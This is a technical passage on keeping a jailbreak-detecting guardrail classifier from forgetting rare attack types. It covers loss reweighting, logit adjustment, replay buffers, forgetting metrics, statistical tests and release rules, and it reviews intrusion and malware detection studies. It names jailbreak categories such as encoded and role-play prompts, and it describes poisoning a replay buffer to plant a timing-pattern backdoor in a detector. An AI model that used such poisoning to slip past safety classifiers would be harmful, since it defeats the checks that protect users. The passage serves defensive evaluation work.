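Logit adjustment changes the scores inside the loss. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, add an offset based on frequency to each logit during training:

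L = −log [ exp(z_y + τ log π_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k + τ log π_k) ],

where y is the correct category and τ is usually 1. The offsets account for how common each category is, so the logits themselves don't have to. In use, the classifier omits the offsets. Alternatively, the operator can train with the ordinary loss and subtract τ log π_c from each logit afterwards.

A small example shows how these corrections differ. Suppose a batch combines 16 new prompts (14 benign and two role-play jailbreaks) with 16 replayed ones (eight benign, seven role-play jailbreaks and one encoded prompt). In total, it has 22 benign prompts, nine role-play jailbreaks and one encoded prompt. The classifier gives the encoded prompt probabilities of 0.4 for benign, 0.1 for role-play and 0.5 for encoded. It gives every other prompt a probability of 0.8 for its correct category and 0.1 for each of the others.

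The table shows the summed gradients on the encoded-prompt logit. The weights are scaled so that a benign prompt has a weight of 1, and β is 0.9 because the counts are tiny. In practice, an operator would count categories over many batches.

| Loss | Upward push from the encoded prompt | Downward push from the other 31 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.50 | 3.10 | −2.60 |
| Inverse frequency | 11.00 | 4.40 | +6.60 |
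| Effective number | 4.51 | 3.52 | +0.98 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.95 | 0.21 | +0.74 |

Without a correction, training on the batch lowers the encoded-prompt logit even though the batch contains an encoded prompt. Inverse-frequency weights reverse this by making the encoded prompt count 22 times as much as a benign one, so a single wrong label could do a lot of harm. Logit adjustment works mainly by shrinking the downward gradient from the other prompts. With the offsets included, the classifier gives the encoded prompt's correct category a probability of only 0.05, so that example keeps raising its category's logit until it is well above the others, though the magnitude of its gradient on that logit can never exceed 1.

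Large weights can also do harm when category sizes are very uneven. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared weighting methods on 100 classes of images. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Largest class relative to smallest | Unweighted | Inverse frequency | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 45.5 | 47.7 | 48.1 |
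| 100 times | 41.6 | 38.2 | 43.3 |
| 200 times | 36.8 | 25.3 | 39.1 |

Inverse-frequency weights helped at the mildest imbalance but reduced performance by more than 11 points at the most severe. The proposed method, which continually adjusts the weights to equalise each class's average loss, reached 43.1% at that same level.

Logit adjustment also performed well in tests on fixed datasets. Menon and colleagues found that using it during training reduced the average error per class from 27.2% to 22.3% on a version of CIFAR-10 with uneven class sizes, and from 38.7% to 33.6% on a large collection of wildlife photographs. Adjusting the logits after training worked almost as well.

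Under replay, the category shares change during training, so Huang and colleagues estimate them from a sliding window of recent merged batches. A short window follows changes quickly but gives noisy estimates, especially for a category that appears only once every few batches. If a category is missing from the window, its estimated share is zero and it drops out of the loss, much as it does under the "labels trick" described earlier.

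### Correcting the same imbalance several times

Each correction makes sense by itself, but together they can overshoot. In the running example, benign prompts outnumber encoded ones by 1,800 to 1 in the stream. A class-balanced buffer of 1,000 slots reduces the ratio to 9.5 to 1, and drawing equal numbers from each category then makes it 1 to 1. If the operator also applies inverse-frequency weights based on the original stream, encoded prompts as a group count 1,800 times as much as benign ones.

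To avoid this, the operator can compute weights from the batches the classifier trains on, after all sampling. If those batches contain equal numbers from each category, every weight is the same and the loss needs no further correction. A balanced buffer alone still leaves the 9.5-to-1 imbalance among replayed examples, and new traffic adds to it, so a smaller correction remains useful.

Menon and colleagues warn against using logit adjustment both during and after training, because the second adjustment distorts probabilities that the first has already balanced. However, an operator can divide one correction between loss weights and logit offsets. Their formula allows weights of π_c^(τ−1) alongside offsets of τ log π_c. The weights make the whole correction when τ is 0, and the offsets make it when τ is 1. At τ = 0.5 in the batch above, the encoded prompt would get about 4.7 times the weight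 of a benign prompt instead of 22 times, and the offsets would supply the rest.

*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) measured the effect of combining balanced sampling with full logit adjustment on images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Correction | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 45.8 | 64.3 | 49.7 | 18.2 |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2 | 62.4 | 48.8 | 26.1 |
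| Both | 45.0 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 31.4 |

Using both gave the best accuracy on rare classes but reduced accuracy on common ones by about 14 points compared with logit adjustment alone. In a guardrail, benign traffic is the common class, so a similar loss would cause many more false alarms. An operator may accept some additional false alarms to catch more rare attacks, but a threshold is easier to adjust and explain than several overlapping corrections.

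### Whether loss weights keep working

Loss weights can lose their effect in a large network that trains for a long time. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights favouring one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, a class's weight had no clear relationship to how often the network predicted that class. Networks trained with different weights agreed with each other about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

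The likely explanation is that a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to trade errors on one class for errors on another, whatever their weights. Cross-entropy loss continues to fall as the network becomes more confident, and in simple linear models this moves the boundary towards the one with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, so repeating or reweighting them doesn't move it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of this effect.

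*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) narrows this conclusion, noting that researchers had demonstrated the failure only for cross-entropy and similar losses. It adds that offsets to the logits have the same weakness unless training stops early or includes regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a common form, restored part of the weighting's effect.

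Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help early in training. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with ten each. Without weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the rare ones. With weights, it learned all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training ends at the same solution with or without weights, but weighting lets the network learn common and rare classes at about the same speed.

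Most guardrail updates are probably short enough for weights to matter. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to lose their influence, while developers typically use three or four. Weights can still lose their influence on stored examples, because the classifier may see them again in every update. Once the loss on a stored attack has fallen to 0.001, a weight of 22 raises its contribution to only 0.022.

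Changing which examples the classifier sees had a more lasting effect than weighting the loss. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class, the network continued to favour the other, and loss weights did not correct this. This fits the earlier image results, where weighted replay closed only part of the gap between random and class-balanced buffers. An operator who can either store more distinct examples of a rare attack or give a few examples more weight should store more examples.

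Weights can also work when an operator retrains only the last layer, because a single layer often cannot separate all the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this for two classes. If the rare class has share π, and the layer has d input features and n training examples, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ), where δ = d/n.

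When the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, the formula gives each rare example a weight of 7, compared with 4 under inverse-frequency weighting. The formula works only if the ratio of features to examples (δ) is less than twice the rare class's share of the data (2π). If attacks make up 1% of the data and the layer has 4,096 features, the operator would need more than 204,800 examples. Otherwise, no weight could equalise the errors on the two classes. The formula assumes idealised data and a squared-error loss, but smaller datasets also needed larger weights in tests on photographs.

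### Memorising a few stored attacks

Frequent replay from a small store can lead a network to memorise details of the stored examples instead of learning the features that define their class. Buzzega and colleagues estimate that in one of their experiments, with a buffer of 500 images and 32 replayed at each step, an image stored early was replayed about 5,000 times.

Balanced sampling makes this worse for rare attacks. Suppose each step replays 16 prompts, drawn equally from the three categories in the 1,000-slot buffer. Over 10,000 steps, each of the 50 stored encoded prompts appears about 1,070 times, compared with about 110 times for each benign prompt. If the buffer held only two encoded prompts, each would appear nearly 27,000 times. The training loss on the stored encoded prompts would fall almost to zero, but new encoded prompts could still get past the classifier.

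Sampling categories in proportion to the square root of their stored counts is a compromise between uniform and class-balanced sampling. It would reduce the appearances of each of the 50 encoded prompts to about 450, still almost three times as many as under uniform sampling.

Buzzega and colleagues instead vary the examples. They store each original image and apply a new random change, such as a crop or a flip, each time they replay it. Some earlier implementations stored an altered image and replayed it unchanged, which lost this variation. For encoded prompts, an operator could decode the stored request, reword it and encode it again. The original label must still fit the new version, and rewording cannot add encoding tricks missing from the stored prompts.

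### What balanced training does to scores

A classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts learns scores that suit a world where half of all prompts are attacks. To convert a score s to the actual share of attacks in traffic, use the same relationship between frequency and probability that makes scores fall when an attack becomes rare:

corrected odds = s/(1 − s) × [π_use/(1 − π_use)] ÷ [π_train/(1 − π_train)].

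Here π_train is the share of attacks in training and π_use is their share in traffic. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

| Score after balanced training | Probability of an attack at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

The same effect makes false alarms a smaller share of all alarms in a balanced test than in real use. Suppose a classifier's threshold catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts. In a test with 1,000 of each, it flags 950 attacks and 10 benign prompts, so 99% of its alarms are correct. In a million real prompts that include 1,000 attacks, it still flags 950 attacks but also 9,990 benign prompts, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are correct.

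With only two labels, the correction does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot improve this trade-off. The operator can use it to work out how much worse a missed attack must be than a false alarm to justify a given threshold. Blocking everything above an uncorrected score of 0.50 makes sense only if a missed attack is at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, the operator should block prompts with a corrected probability above about 1%, which corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.91.

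A guardrail's scores fall when attacks make up a smaller share of its training mix. If its threshold is fixed, it can then start to miss attacks even though it still distinguishes them from benign traffic as well as before, and the operator might mistake this for forgetting. Resetting the threshold after each update so that it flags the same share of held-out benign traffic removes most of this effect.

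Loss weights complicate the correction because they change the effective share of attacks in the training data. Attacks that make up 20% of the examples but have four times the weight count as 50%. When several corrections overlap, the effective share may be hard to calculate. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates it from the average probability the trained model assigns to each class, and uses the estimate to rescale the model's scores. This raised the accuracy of a range of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on two large image datasets.

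Buzzega and colleagues correct the bias towards new classes more directly, by fitting a scale and an offset for the logits of the latest classes. They fit both on the replay buffer, whereas the earlier method they adapted used separate validation data. Separate data are safer for a rare attack, because a classifier that has memorised its stored examples will score them higher than new ones.

All these corrections assume that the scores are reliable probabilities, and Menon and colleagues note that neural networks' scores often are not. They also assume that each category looks the same in training as in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this is hard to ensure for rare classes, because a few examples may not represent the whole class. If attackers have switched to a new encoding since the stored prompts arrived, adjusting for frequency will not make the classifier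 recognise it.

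## Measuring whether a rare attack type has been lost

To tell whether an update has made a classifier forget an attack, an operator must measure its performance on each attack category separately, before and after the update. Each category needs enough test cases to distinguish a real loss from chance, but there are few for rare attacks.

### Scores from one table of results

In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) retested their model on every task after it learned each new one. The table below shows the same test for a guardrail that learns one kind of attack at each of four updates. The figures are invented and show recall in percent. The last row is for joint training, in which a model learns from all the data at once.

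| | Encoded prompts | Role-play | Split requests | Requests inside code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 80 | – | – | – |
| After update 2 | 90 | 85 | – | – |
| After update 3 | 60 | 88 | 90 | – |
| After update 4 | 40 | 90 | 88 | 92 |
| Joint training | 88 | 92 | 91 | 95 |

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania et al., 2018) defines a category's forgetting score as its best earlier result minus its current one. After update 4, the score is 90 − 40 = 50 points for encoded prompts, 88 − 90 = −2 for role-play and 90 − 88 = 2 for split requests. These average 16.7. Requests inside code have no score yet because they have no earlier result.

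Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced backward transfer, which is the current result minus the result just after the model first learned the category. The three values are −40, 5 and −2, and they average −12.3. For encoded prompts, backward transfer shows a smaller loss than the forgetting score because it is measured from the initial 80%, not from the 90% reached at update 2.

Papers also define forgetting differently. Ariffin and colleagues count a negative forgetting score as zero, which would raise the average here to 17.3. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of malware classifiers, uses the absolute value of the average backward transfer when that average is negative, which would give 12.3. All these averages hide the 50-point loss on encoded prompts.

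Comparing the guardrail with the joint model measures how much the guardrail has failed to learn or keep. Chaudhry and colleagues compare the two models on the newest category and call the gap intransigence. Here it is 95 − 92 = 3 points. Ariffin and colleagues compare overall scores instead. With average recall as the overall score, the gap is 91.5 − 77.5 = 14 points. Intransigence is of little use by itself. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that plain fine-tuning did best on it, because nothing held back the learning of new classes.

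Joint training also helps with a known weakness of the forgetting score. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), an earlier survey, points out that results on old classes fall partly because the model has more classes to tell apart. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) similarly criticizes the score for counting confusion between similar classes as forgetting. In the table, the joint model has to distinguish the same four categories and still catches 88% of encoded prompts, so the harder task probably explains only about 2 of the 50 points lost.

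Small test sets inflate the forgetting score because it depends on the best of several noisy results, which is usually a lucky one. Suppose a classifier's true recall stays at 80% and each update's result comes from ten test prompts. If the results varied independently, the average score after ten updates would be about 16 percentage points, even though the classifier had forgotten nothing. Retesting the same prompts reduces the variation but doesn't remove all of the bias.

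### What overall accuracy hides

Overall accuracy barely changes when a classifier loses a rare category, as the earlier example with ten encoded prompts showed. Real test sets can be far more uneven. The test set that Ariffin and colleagues used has 227,723 network flows, and two of them are Heartbleed attacks. A detector that missed both would lose less than 0.001 percentage points of accuracy.

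In the version of the experiment where benign traffic returned at every update, plain fine-tuning ended with 77% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.35. A detector that labelled every flow benign would also have had about 77% accuracy. Macro-F1 reveals this failure, but it depends heavily on the two Heartbleed flows. With eight classes, missing one of them lowers macro-F1 by about 0.04.

### How much a few test cases can show

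If a classifier's true miss rate is m, and the test cases are independent, it catches all n of them with probability (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Test cases, all caught | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
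| 300 | 1% |

For larger n, 3/n is a good approximation. These bounds are one-sided because the question is how high the miss rate could be. Statistical software usually reports two-sided intervals, whose upper ends are 84% for two cases and 7% for 50.

The most common error bars fail here because they use the standard error √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the measured recall and n is the number of test cases. This is zero when r is 100%, so two catches out of two would appear to prove that the classifier never misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. Even with 100 test cases, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

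They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard correction for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, and consider exact bounds like those in the table too cautious. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every recall as equally likely puts the miss rate below 63% after two catches out of two, and below 5.7% after 50 out of 50. With only two cases, the result depends heavily on that initial assumption, so the exact bound is safer for deciding whether to release a classifier.

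In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing two versions of a classifier by testing both on the same cases and analysing the difference on each case. Suppose the old version catches 45 of 50 encoded prompts and the new one catches 40. The new version might miss five prompts that the old one caught and gain none. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance that all five changes would be losses is 3%. If the new version instead loses ten prompts and gains five, the chance of at least ten losses among the 15 changes is 15%. Recall falls by the same amount in both cases, but the second is much weaker evidence of a real loss.

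Testing many categories also produces false findings. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will show a loss when none has occurred is 87%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers standard corrections for this. One of them, Holm's method, requires the strongest result to have a p-value below 0.05/40, or 0.125%. With no gains, a category would need at least ten losses to reach that level, so one with nine test prompts could not reach it even if the new version missed all nine. Such corrections suit research claims better than release decisions about rare attacks.

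### Why variants are not separate test cases

These calculations assume independent cases, but attackers reuse templates. Suppose 50 encoded prompts come from five templates, with ten prompts each. The classifier will probably catch most of a template's ten prompts or miss most of them, depending on whether it recognises the template.

Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much correlation within groups reduces the information in a sample. It equals 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the same reasoning to repeated test questions. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, so 50 prompts carry about as much information as six independent ones. A classifier that catches all 50 could still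 have a miss rate of up to about 39%, compared with 6% if the prompts were independent.

Miller measured this effect on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions. Piet and colleagues drew jailbreaks repeatedly from 76 shared prompts, an extreme case of such grouping for a guardrail.

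The usual corrections for grouped data need many groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction Miller recommends still gave unreliable intervals on small datasets. Resampling whole groups, as *evalci* does, cannot show the uncertainty when the classifier catches every case, because every resample is also perfect. For a rare attack, treating each template or campaign as one case is simpler and safer. If the classifier catches everything from five independent templates, its true miss rate across templates could still be as high as 45%.

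Variants can also make a test too easy. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) warn that training on one variant of a malware family may let a detector identify many others in the test. Prompts from the same source can have a similar effect. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 public datasets. On an ordinary random split, a detector had a 99.6% chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless prompt. This fell to 91.2% when Fomin held out each whole dataset in turn. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, so the detectors may have learned signs of the source as well as signs of an attack.

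Before testing, developers can search the training data for near-copies of the test prompts. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, compared each test instruction with its closest match in the training data, using a model that scores similarity of meaning. On every benchmark, at least 99.7% of the test instructions scored below 0.90, where 1 is the maximum. This check may miss two prompts that apply the same encoding trick to different requests, so analysts also need to record each prompt's template or campaign.

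### A test of forgetting

A sound test follows the order in which data would reach a deployed classifier:

1. As labelled attacks arrive, assign whole campaigns either to training or to a held-out set for their category. Held-out examples never enter the buffer.
2. Train each update only on data that had arrived by then.
3. Set the threshold so that the classifier flags a fixed share of held-out benign traffic, such as 0.1%.
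4. Test the classifier on the held-out set of every category seen so far and on the next period's traffic.
5. Repeat the whole sequence with several random seeds and with each method under comparison.

In step 4, the held-out sets of old attacks measure what the classifier has retained, and the next period's traffic measures how well it handles change. For the second test, *TESSERACT* (2018) requires that all training data be older than the test data, that the benign and malicious examples in each test period come from the same dates, and that the share of attacks be realistic. Kan and colleagues found that removing biases in timing and class shares could lower the measured performance of well-known Android malware detectors by up to 50%.

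Without a limit on false alarms, a guardrail could avoid any measured forgetting by blocking everything. The benign sample must be large, because a limit of 0.1% allows only one false alarm in 1,000 prompts and ten in 10,000. It should also include harmless prompts that resemble each attack, such as ordinary requests containing Base64, whose false-alarm rate is measured separately. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ignoring the rarity of attacks as a common error in this field.

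Training with several random seeds shows how much the results depend on chance in training. Ariffin and colleagues used only one seed, so small differences between the methods they compared could be due to chance. Testing five seeds on the same 20 prompts produces 100 results, but still covers only 20 prompts. Miller's advice to average repeated answers to each prompt before calculating the error therefore applies here too.

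Plain fine-tuning shows how much the classifier forgets without protection, and full retraining shows how much of that loss is avoidable. To measure what balancing and decay contribute, researchers also need to test replay with a random buffer and with a class-balanced one, each with and without decay, using the same buffer size and number of training steps. They can then remove one attack from the training stream for 4, 13 or 26 weeks and measure the classifier's recall on that attack after every update, without waiting for it to vanish from real traffic.

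Holding out prompts for testing leaves fewer for the replay buffer. If only 50 encoded prompts exist, reserving 20 for testing leaves 30 for the buffer. Analysts can write more, but new prompts based on the same few templates add little information. Repeatedly choosing the classifier version that scores best on the same 20 prompts also inflates its measured performance, so a final test needs prompts not used in earlier choices.

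### Blocking an update

A release rule can compare each candidate's score on the category with the best score of any released version. Comparing it only with the previous release's score would let small losses accumulate. For example, a limit of 5 points per update would allow ten successive losses of 4 points.

For small categories, counting missed prompts is clearer than using percentage points. Suppose there are 40 categories with ten independent test prompts each, and an earlier version of the classifier caught them all. Random variation in training gives a new version a 1% chance of missing any given prompt. The table shows how often each of three possible rules would block an update when only this random variation is present, and how often each would detect a real fall in one category's recall.

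| Block if any category has | No real loss | Recall falls to 80% | Recall falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 miss or more | 98% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 2 misses or more | 16% | 62% | 99% |
| 3 misses or more | 0.5% | 32% | 95% |

Blocking at two misses, with an analyst reviewing any single miss, is a reasonable compromise in this example. The two-miss threshold would still fail to catch more than a third of drops to 80% detection, and only more test cases can reduce both missed drops and false alarms at once. A category with two or three test prompts needs a manual check, whatever its score.

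When the rule blocks an update, the old version stays in service while engineers add examples of the affected category and retrain. In the meantime, the old version may miss the new attacks that prompted the update. An analyst may therefore need the authority to approve a release despite a loss, recording the reason and a date for repairing it. Analysts should use the same record to note when they retire a category, so that none is dropped from the test by accident.

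### Duties that come with stored data

The buffer and the held-out sets may contain real users' prompts, including personal information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it and gives people a right to have it erased, with exceptions. Privacy also limits research. Piet and colleagues built their dataset from public sources because they could not test on model providers' own traffic.

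A retention limit can delete all the original examples of a rare attack, even from a balanced buffer that never removes rare categories. If an operator must delete prompts after 180 days, an attack that has been absent for 26 weeks will have no original examples left. Before the deadline, analysts can write new examples that use the same technique but contain nothing from the user's text. Removing only the names from the original prompts may not be enough, because other details can identify a person.

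To act on a deletion request, the operator must find every copy of the user's prompts, including reworded versions and copies in test sets and backups, so each stored example needs a record of its origin. Deleting an example does not remove its influence on a classifier that has already trained on it. Deletion can also leave a rare category with too few examples, so engineers should recount the examples after every deletion. If a test set changes, they should rerun the old classifier on the new set before comparing it with a candidate.

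Corrupted stored examples can damage every later update. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the buffer against tampering, auditing its contents for anomalies and periodically rechecking stored labels and features. An operator can restrict who may change the buffer, log every change and record a checksum, a short code computed from the data, for each example and its label. If the checksum no longer matches, the example or its label has changed since it was stored. Checksums can't detect labels that were wrong from the start, so analysts also need to relabel a sample from every category without seeing the existing labels. Keeping the held-out sets in a separate system with different access rights makes it less likely that one fault will corrupt both the training data and the test meant to detect the damage.

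## Results from intrusion and malware detection

In experiments on network traffic and malware, replay prevents most of the forgetting that plain fine-tuning causes. The experiments provide much less evidence about rare attacks and class balancing. Some leave out the rarest categories, and the others average results over many attacks, which can hide the forgetting of a single category.

### Eight kinds of traffic in four rounds

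Ariffin and colleagues trained their intrusion detector in four rounds. The first covered benign traffic and GoldenEye, a tool for overloading web servers. The second added two similar tools, Hulk and Slowhttptest. The third added slowloris, another tool for overloading servers, and FTP-Patator, which guesses passwords for file servers. The fourth added Heartbleed and SSH-Patator, which guesses passwords for remote logins. Benign traffic appeared only in the first round in one scenario and in all four rounds in the other.

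The experiment compared replay with plain fine-tuning and three other methods. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier classes. Learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the updated network to match the old network's outputs on new data. iCaRL stores 2,000 examples and assigns each input to the class whose stored examples have the most similar features on average. Replay stored 1%, 5% or 10% of past training data, with either "proportional" or "balanced" class shares.

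The table gives results after the last round, with accuracy in percent.

| Method | Benign once: accuracy | Macro-F1 | Benign always: accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.001 | 77.1 | 0.354 |
| EWC | 3.2 | 0.035 | 77.0 | 0.349 |
| LwF | 7.0 | 0.123 | 78.3 | 0.583 |
| iCaRL | 87.7 | 0.545 | 94.7 | 0.724 |
| Proportional replay, 1% | 99.67 | 0.947 | 99.65 | 0.972 |
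| Proportional replay, 5% | 99.89 | 0.989 | 99.86 | 0.995 |
| Proportional replay, 10% | 99.94 | 0.995 | 99.83 | 0.991 |
| "Balanced" replay, 1% | 99.49 | 0.935 | 99.80 | 0.964 |
| "Balanced" replay, 5% | 99.87 | 0.928 | 99.80 | 0.987 |
| "Balanced" replay, 10% | 99.94 | 0.995 | 99.89 | 0.996 |
| Joint training | 99.97 | 0.998 | 99.55 | 0.980 |

Class sizes almost fully explain the accuracy of plain fine-tuning. Heartbleed and SSH-Patator make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test flows, so a detector that recognised only these two would have an accuracy of 0.5%. If it also recognised benign traffic but labelled all the older attacks benign, its accuracy would be 77.1% and its macro-F1 0.36. Plain fine-tuning produced nearly the same figures in the second scenario. Including benign traffic in every round therefore seems to have preserved the detector's ability to recognise benign traffic but not the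 older attacks.

Ariffin and colleagues found the same pattern with three other network designs. When benign traffic was always present, the average accuracy of plain fine-tuning rose from 3% to 77%. EWC and LwF reached 89% and 88%, but their macro-F1 stayed between about 0.32 and 0.37.

Replay did far better. With benign traffic seen only once, even the 1% stores brought accuracy within half a point of joint training, although 1% of the training data includes only 62 GoldenEye flows and 33 Slowhttptest flows. The detector drew its batches from a single pool of new and stored flows, so replay's share of training depended on how much new data arrived. In this scenario, a 1% store would make up about 4% of the pool in the second round, 45% in the third and 66% in the last.

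These results do not cover forgetting of the rarest attack, Heartbleed, which has only seven training flows. It appears in the last round, so no later update could make the detector forget it. Among attacks introduced in earlier rounds, the smallest was Slowhttptest, with 3,299 training flows.

### Was the balanced buffer balanced?

Ariffin and colleagues cite class-balancing reservoir sampling (CBRS) as the method behind their balanced buffer, but they describe the buffer as keeping the same percentage of every class, which gives large classes more space. The table shows what a 1% buffer would hold before the last round, both under that description and with equal shares for the six classes.

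| Class | Training flows | 1% of the class | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 523,263 | 5,233 | 1,133 |
| Hulk | 138,644 | 1,386 | 1,133 |
| GoldenEye | 6,176 | 62 | 1,133 |
| FTP-Patator | 4,763 | 48 | 1,133 |
| slowloris | 3,477 | 35 | 1,133 |
| Slowhttptest | 3,299 | 33 | 1,133 |

With equal shares, the buffer would hold about 34 times as many Slowhttptest flows. The proportional buffer in the comparison also samples each class according to its frequency, so the two buffers, as described, should have almost the same contents. With a 10% store and benign traffic seen once, they produced identical results on all six reported measures, to four decimal places. The code may balance classes in some other way, but the experiment as described does not test equal shares.

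Even at face value, the scores do not show that balanced replay is better. With benign traffic always present, proportional replay had the higher final macro-F1 at the 1% and 5% budgets, and balanced replay only at 10%. When Ariffin and colleagues averaged macro-F1 over all four rounds, balanced replay was also ahead at 1%, by 0.988 to 0.985.

A single misclassified flow could account for gaps this small. If a detector catches both Heartbleed flows in the test set but also mislabels one other flow as Heartbleed, that class's F1 falls from 1 to 0.8, and macro-F1 falls by 0.025. That is about three times the largest final gap between the two buffers in this scenario.

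The gap was larger when benign traffic was seen once and the store was 5%, with balanced replay scoring a macro-F1 of 0.928, 0.070 below joint training. Across eight classes, this is a total F1 loss of 0.56, which could come from one class or several. Ariffin and colleagues do not report scores by class or explain the gap, but five false Heartbleed alarms among the 227,723 test flows would account for nearly all of it. Accuracy also rose between the 1% and 5% stores while macro-F1 fell, which suggests that the errors were in a very small class.

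Every result also comes from a single seed, so random variation in training adds uncertainty. Joint training uses all the data at once and should score about the same in both scenarios, but its macro-F1 was 0.998 in one and 0.980 in the other. This difference is more than twice the largest final gap between the two buffers when benign traffic was always present. The experiment therefore strongly supports replay but gives no usable evidence for or against balancing.

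### Attacks on the buffer

Ariffin and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker can change the stored examples. The first attack gave every stored flow a wrong label chosen at random from the other classes in the store. With a store size of 1%, final accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, and larger stores made little difference. The resulting accuracy is close to the share of the test set made up of the two newest attack types, the only ones whose labels the attacker had not yet been able to corrupt.

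An operator would notice such a collapse immediately, but the second attack was harder to detect. It set the timing features of some stored attack flows to a fixed pattern and labelled those flows benign. Replay then trained the detector to classify this pattern as harmless, and an attacker can produce it by pacing the packets. Overall accuracy stayed at 99.9% with a 1% store and 97.8% with a 10% store.

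Ariffin and colleagues estimated how often the altered attacks got through for nine combinations of store size and training round. Six estimates were between 95% and 100%. The other three exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a success rate. They attribute these to very small samples and to test data that still contained changes from an earlier round. The six valid estimates are enough to show the danger. Macro-F1 fell from 0.996 to between 0.968 and 0.893, but a held-out test without the timing pattern could not reveal the backdoor.

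### Malware families that come and go

Malware tests cover many more categories than the intrusion experiment. In *MADAR*, Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) counted 913 malware families in the January 2018 portion of EMBER, a public dataset of Windows files. Only 551 of those families reappeared in February, along with 425 new ones. A detector trained only on February's files would have no examples of the other 362. Rahman and colleagues warn that an attacker could reuse old malware after a detector has forgotten it.

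The replay method, MADAR, divides the replay budget among malware families, either equally or in proportion to their size. It then chooses half of each family's examples from typical files and half from outliers. The Isolation Forest algorithm finds the outliers by repeatedly splitting the data at random, since unusual files usually separate from the rest after only a few splits. This mix is meant to preserve the variety within each family. Large families in EMBER form several separate clusters, so sampling only near a family's centre can miss much of that variety.

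MADAR's budget limits only how many old files go into each update. The published algorithm keeps every file in a permanent pool and selects from it again for each update, which saves training time but not storage. MADAR's results may therefore not carry over to a small buffer, which cannot recover examples it has discarded.

In one test, a network learned to identify 100 Windows malware families, starting with 50 and adding five in each of ten updates. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Fine-tuning without replay scored 26.5%, and retraining on all the data scored 86.5%.

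| Old files per update | Random choice | MADAR, proportional | MADAR, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.9 | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| 500 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| 1,000 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 79.4 |
| 5,000 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 83.8 |
| 20,000 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 85.8 |

With a very small budget, both versions of MADAR did much better than random choice. With 5,000 files or more, the proportional version did no better than random choice, while the equal-shares version scored one to two points higher. The pattern was the same for Android apps. With 5,000 old apps, random choice scored 83.0%, proportional MADAR 82.9% and equal-shares MADAR 86.8%.

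This is better evidence for class balancing than the intrusion experiment, because the shares actually differed and each experiment ran about 10 to 15 times. At the larger budgets, the gain seems to come from equal shares rather than the search for outliers. But Rahman and colleagues did not test equal shares with random selection within each family, so the two effects may depend on each other.

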